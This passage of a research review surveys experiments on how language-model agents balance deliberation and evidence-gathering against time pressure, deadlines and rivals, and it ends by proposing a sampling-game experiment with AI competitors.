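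Researchers also have a reason to hide data that their rivals could use. Hill and Stein note that economists once cited structural biology as a field where researchers deliberately delayed sharing their data. From around 1999, most journals required researchers to upload a structure before publishing a paper about it.

### From people to AI agents

Some of these findings don't depend on human psychology. In the sampling game, a player who chooses after the rival usually gets the worse urn, so an AI agent that wanted the better urn and faced very fast rivals should also draw only once. The simulations specify only what the players want and how they choose.

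These results assume that both players draw at the same speed. If an AI agent could draw nine times while its rival drew once, it could choose just as soon and get the better urn about 85% of the time instead of 63%. The agent would then search fairly thoroughly while its rival hurried.

Other findings may reflect human habits that an AI agent needn't share. People seem to dislike taking an urn they haven't looked in. Frey suggests that they may also hurry because they want to make the choice themselves rather than accept what is left. Even without a rival, they stop after 14 or 18 free draws, perhaps because they are bored or can't remember more results. An agent without these limits might draw hundreds of times when alone, so a fast rival could reduce its research far more than it reduces people's.

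None of the experiments varied how much people cared about the distant future. In the Basel experiment, the games were short and the average bonus was about 1.20 Swiss francs. Structural biologists plan over years, but they also want credit, which depends on being first. The evidence from people therefore doesn't show how much a very long horizon would protect research from competition.

It also doesn't show what an AI agent would learn from losing. Markant's players searched less after a rival had chosen before them, and an AI system that learned from rewards might do the same if it often lost to rivals during training. But the consortium scientists, who did much the same work as other structural biologists without the same reward for being first, didn't rush their work on important proteins. An AI agent's response may likewise depend on whether its training rewarded it for finishing first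 or for being right.

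## Experiments with AI agents under time pressure and competition

Most recent experiments on AI agents and time use language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these models reason in writing before they answer, so longer deliberation takes more tokens and more time. These experiments therefore usually measure research in the form of deliberation, and only a few let the agent decide whether to gather new evidence.

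### Whether models respond to a clock

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test called BombRush. A language model had to cross an eight-by-eight grid and reach a hidden bomb before it went off, using a signal that gave the bomb's distance and direction. The timer ran down as the model wrote out its reasoning. If 500 tokens used up 5 seconds, for example, a model that wrote 1,000 tokens before each step lost 10 seconds every time.

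Two of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less before each step as time ran out. Qwen-2.5-72B was brief throughout and hardly changed. The fourth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote much less after its first step even without a timer, though the drop was larger with one. Llama and QwQ seem to have responded to the clock, and not just to having less to work out as they got close to the bomb, because they didn't shorten their reasoning in a version with a treasure and no time limit.

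In a harder version, the bomb moves, and the agent must either give up a move to find out where it is or take a step using old information. This comes closer to a choice between research and action. Wang and colleagues' token counts measure how long the models reasoned in this version, not how often they chose to look.

Models also write less when a user says they are in a hurry. Across six models, adding such a statement shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on the easiest set of questions and 5.5% on the hardest. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier questions and rose for five of the six models on the hardest. No deadline applied, so the wording of a request can by itself shorten a model's reasoning.

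### Thinking while the world moves on

An agent that responds to a clock may still think too slowly to keep up. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that continue while the agent reasons. In Freeway the agent crosses a busy road, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner. If the agent has no action ready when the game moves on, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score possible in that game.

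The researchers measured time in tokens to keep hardware from affecting the results. The game moved once every 32,000 tokens at the lowest pressure and once every 4,000 at the highest. A planning agent reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves. Its average score fell from 0.92 at the lowest pressure to 0.05 at the highest, mainly because its plans were out of date. If a plan takes 16,000 tokens and the game moves every 4,000, the game has moved four times before the agent begins to follow the plan. In one case, the agent's snake hit a wall because it had kept moving while the agent reasoned.

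Time pressure made little difference to a reactive agent, which limits its reasoning so that it can act at every step, but its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones. Cutting off the planning agent's reasoning at the time limit usually left it without a useful move, and it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent.

Wen and colleagues got better results with an agent that runs two threads. One thread keeps planning, while the other reads the unfinished plan and the latest state of the game and picks a move in time. This lets the agent study and act simultaneously, but its score still fell by about a third, from 0.90 to 0.58, as time pressure rose.

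*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game, to compare GPT-6.1-sol and Jev. GPT-6.1-sol is a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev chooses from a list of permitted actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In a game of Snake that moves every two thirds of a second, the snake would move about 28 times before GPT-6.1-sol produced one response.

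Speed alone didn't produce good scores. One of the fastest models responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42, while the highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds and averaged 16.62.

*Gaia2* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer tasks where events continue while they work. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks. In all three sets of tests, long deliberation that helps an agent when there is no time pressure can make it fail when events continue while it thinks.

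### Training with the clock running

Developers usually train reasoning models on tasks where nothing changes until the model answers. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) tested whether different training would help. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by rewarding it for success in versions of Snake and Frogger, a game where a frog crosses lanes of traffic.

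The method adds three things to ordinary training. First, the game moves after a set number of tokens, whether or not the agent has acted. Second, the agent receives each new state of the game while it is still reasoning, so it can change its mind. Third, the game starts slowly and speeds up during training. It began at one move per 1,600 tokens, and the interval was cut by the same percentage every 40 training steps, about 19% for an agent that finished at 50 tokens per move.

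To see what each part contributed, the researchers added them one at a time and measured the average reward in Snake, where 1 is a perfect result:

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per move | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens per move | New task, 200 tokens per move | New task, 50 tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clock | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Running clock | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
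| Also new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Also a clock that speeds up | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The running clock made the largest difference under the most time pressure. On the new task at 50 tokens per move, it accounted for 0.51 of the 0.59 total gain. Receiving new states during reasoning helped mainly when the agent had more time to use them.

Across both games, the fully trained agent lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones when the time limit dropped from 400 to 50 tokens per move. An agent trained without time limits lost at least 97% on every task. A third agent, which also trained under time limits but had its reasoning cut off whenever it reached the limit, lost 43% on familiar tasks and 54% on new ones.

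In a new Frogger task at 50 tokens per move, the agent trained without a clock never made a wrong move, but it lost every game because traffic hit it while it was still thinking. The agent with the cutoff always moved in time, but it lost 76% of its games through wrong moves. The fully trained agent had learned to avoid both too much research and too little. It won 69% of its games, lost 19% through inaction and lost 12% through wrong moves.

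Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games, and measured time in tokens instead of seconds. Their method also requires control over how fast the environment moves, which trainers don't have in the physical world. The traffic in Frogger is a hazard, but it doesn't compete with the frog for anything or react to what the frog does.

### Learning between attempts

An agent with no time to think during a task may be able to think beforehand. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for the faster Jev. Between games, the teacher studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused games and drafted instructions. Jev then tested the drafts with the clock running, and the teacher revised them. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

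After two rounds, Jev's average score on tasks that neither model had practised rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and it improved in all six types of game. The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models, though some did worse in particular games.

The practice was essential. The score after one round was 19.35 when both teacher and student practiced, but 13.08, slightly below the starting point, when the teacher wrote instructions only from records of Jev's failures.

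Slow research was therefore still valuable despite time pressure during play, but the pressure changed when it was worth doing. A mining company, similarly, might study a region's geology between contests over individual plots. This works only if later situations resemble earlier ones. In a single contest for a unique prize, the teacher would have no failures to study.

### Answers that miss a deadline

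Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied hard deadlines, after which an answer has no value. Their agent decides what to do with simulated laboratory samples after seeing a few noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting one scores 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample. Because the researchers specified every probability, they could calculate the best decision exactly.

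An experiment compared two modes of the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast mode that answers directly and a thinking mode that can reason first. Without a deadline, thinking reduced average regret, the expected payoff an agent loses by not making the best decision, from 0.268 to 0.057.

Much of this improvement came from doing less of another kind of research, as longer deliberation led the agent to request fewer pointless measurements. The agent could ask to measure the sample again or adjust the process, but the schedule left too little time for either. Asking to continue when it should have accepted the sample accounted for 0.189 of the regret in fast mode and 0.043 in thinking mode. The instructions did not describe the decision as final, so the agent had to work this out from the timings.

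In a second experiment, the agent could only accept or reject. With 60 seconds to answer, it earned 0.123 more per decision with thinking than in fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, about 45% of the answers with thinking arrived late, and the advantage fell to 0.005.

Barazandeh and colleagues then recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and checked which would have met the 2.1-second deadline. With thinking enabled, on-time answers were on average 0.051 better than rejecting the sample. Late answers would have been 0.251 better, about five times as much. Of the on-time answers, 96% used no thinking tokens.

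This matters for anyone estimating what a slower agent would achieve. A natural estimate multiplies the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer, but late and on-time answers may differ in value. Let π be the share of answers that are valid, meaning that the system could act on them, and let t be the share of valid answers that arrive on time. Let v_on and v_late be the average gains over the fallback from on-time and late answers. The estimate is

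πt[t·v_on + (1 − t)v_late]

while the gain actually delivered is πt·v_on. Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

B = πt(1 − t)(v_late − v_on) = −π Cov(T, v)

In the last expression, T is 1 for an on-time answer and 0 for a late one, v is the answer's gain, and Cov(T, v) is their covariance. If the more valuable answers tend to be late, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

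Suppose all answers are valid and half are on time, and that the on-time answers gain 0.05 while the late ones would have gained 0.35. Multiplying the on-time share by the average gain of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the agent delivers only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The error of 0.075 is the on-time share times the late share times the difference in gain, or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3. For the recorded answers, the same calculation gives a predicted gain from thinking of 0.073 per decision, but the deadline reduced it to 0.023.

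An agent that practises rational metareasoning weighs each computation's expected benefit against the time it takes, but it could make the same mistake if it relied on averages. Harder decisions can make the problem worse. In a comparison of several models, Claude Opus 5.5's median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. It chose the best action in 88% of the hard decisions, but almost none of that benefit would have arrived within 2.1 seconds.

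The size of these effects depends on the model and the task. In a repeat with 300 decisions, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones, 0.206 against 0.066. Fast mode delivered more than thinking in the main study, but thinking delivered slightly more in the repeat, by a margin that could be due to chance. The researchers detected no benefit from thinking and no effect of the deadline for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode already made good decisions. They also can't tell whether late answers were worth more because of the thinking or because the model thought longer about decisions where it had more to gain.

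Telling Haiku and Opus the real deadline in the prompt, instead of 60 seconds, made little difference to what they delivered. The estimated changes were at most 0.02 per decision, although changes of nearly 0.05 are consistent with the data.

A system can also request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, then use the thinking answer if it arrives before the deadline. On recorded answers, this earned 0.0077 more per decision than using whichever single mode was better at each deadline, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone.

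### Too little exploration without any pressure

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found that language models often explore too little even without a time limit or a rival. Competition is therefore not necessarily the reason an agent explores little in a contest.

In each of 50 rounds, a model gave an arithmetic question to one of two partners. The model didn't know that one partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but it could see how often it had chosen each partner and how often each had succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. For comparison, the researchers ran a standard algorithm that gives each option a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as it tries that option more. The algorithm usually tried both partners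 and then favored the better one.

An agent that explores well could still choose the worse partner, because the two partners are hard to tell apart. Even if it gave 25 questions to each, the better partner would have the better record only about 72% of the time. The stronger evidence of poor exploration is that the models stopped comparing partners early, when they had almost no data on either.

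In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues had models choose which other models to consult and told them to balance exploration and exploitation. The models often did worse than if they had chosen at random. Results improved when an algorithm with an explicit exploration bonus chose instead. The three models in the two-partner test are all older than GPT-6.1-sol, so newer models may explore better.

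### Ability and disposition

Most of the experiments measure an agent's ability to trade time against accuracy, which means judging how much research a decision deserves and stopping there. The thesis about competition instead concerns what happens to an agent's disposition to seek knowledge when a rival appears. This disposition is a tendency to gather information that will be useful, including for goals far in the future.

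An agent's curiosity is easy to confuse with the effects of its training or its skill at exploring. In Frogger, the agent trained without a clock kept thinking until a car hit it, but this doesn't show that it was unusually curious, because its training had never penalized slow thinking. Likewise, a model that settles on a partner after three rounds may be bad at exploring, and a better algorithm would make it look more curious without changing its goals.

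None of these experiments varied how far ahead the agent looked, but Choi and colleagues' task could be extended to do this. An agent that picks a partner at random gets 55% of the answers right on average, and one that knows the better partner gets 60%. Knowing the better partner is therefore worth 2.5 more correct answers over 50 rounds and 25 more over 500. An agent that takes the number of rounds into account should compare the partners for longer when there are 500. If it doesn't, the longer horizon hasn't given it the extra motive for research that competition is supposed to cancel.

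### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which language-model agents bought meals or building work for customers, and other agents represented the competing restaurants and contractors. Each buying agent had instructions to find a business that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price, so it did its research by contacting businesses and comparing their offers.

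The buying agents seldom compared offers. They chose the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first, but some results fall outside that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models, so their choices seem to have depended on when the replies arrived.

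Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12, and the first one stays open while the agent waits. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $10 on average, while one that waits for three and takes the cheapest pays $9. The agent loses almost nothing by waiting if there is no rival buyer or deadline.

The test of search order used three identical businesses. If the offers in the test of reply times were identical too, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first one, though it couldn't have known that without looking at the others.

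Giving the buying agents more options made their results worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Contacting more businesses doesn't help an agent that accepts the first reply, because later replies can't change its decision.

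Bansal and colleagues didn't vary competition between buyers, so the experiment doesn't show that rivals make an agent investigate less. But it does show that when buyers are hasty, a seller such as a restaurant could gain more customers by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

### Agents that compete on speed

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a race between agents. In its trading simulation, which uses historical market data, agents decide whether to trade when a profitable gap opens between buying and selling prices, and those that respond sooner get better prices. In its second test, agents fight each other in the video game *Street Fighter*.

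The researchers made agents faster by using smaller models or storing the models' numbers less precisely, which tends to lower the quality of their decisions. In each test, results improved as the agents became faster, then fell once the loss of quality outweighed the gain in speed. Speed mattered more in *Street Fighter*, where agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. Trading also required accuracy, since a fast but mistaken trade loses money. Software that adjusted a model's size and precision to suit each task raised the win rate by up to 80% and the daily trading return by up to 26.52%.

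Slow deliberation puts an agent at a disadvantage against these rivals, much as in a preemption game. But the agents don't choose how much to investigate. All the trading agents receive the same information at the same moments, and the software determines how fast they respond.

Agents that share a computer can also slow each other's research, even if they don't want the same prize. Barazandeh and colleagues sent requests to Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor, with a 45-second deadline. With 8 requests at once, 79.2% of the answers that included thinking arrived on time. With 56 requests, the processor produced three times as much text in total, but only 1.4% of the answers that included thinking arrived on time. Fast answers met the deadline in both cases. An agent on a crowded computer may therefore have to deliberate less to meet a deadline.

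### An experiment still to do

No published experiment seems to have measured how much an AI agent investigates before acting when it has a rival, although a brief search could easily miss one. Researchers could adapt the sampling game that psychologists have used with people, in which a player can keep drawing samples until a rival chooses.

Researchers would first need to count how many times the same agent draws evidence when it has no rival. If it stops after two or three draws, as Choi and colleagues' results suggest it might, a rival could reduce its research only slightly. Counting draws separately from tokens would show whether the agent gathers less evidence under competition or only thinks for less time.

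A second comparison could replace the rival with a random event that ends the search equally often and leaves the agent with the same options. If the agent searches less against the rival than against the random event, it is responding to more than the risk of running out of time. Researchers could then let the agent use what it learns in 5 later games or in 500, to see whether a longer horizon restores the research it skipped because of the rival.

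Researchers would need to word the instructions carefully, since models write less when a user says they are in a hurry. An agent might cut its search short because the prompt mentions a competitor, even if that competitor never moves first. To test for this, researchers could warn some agents about a rival that always waits, and let others learn from repeated losses that their rival is fast.
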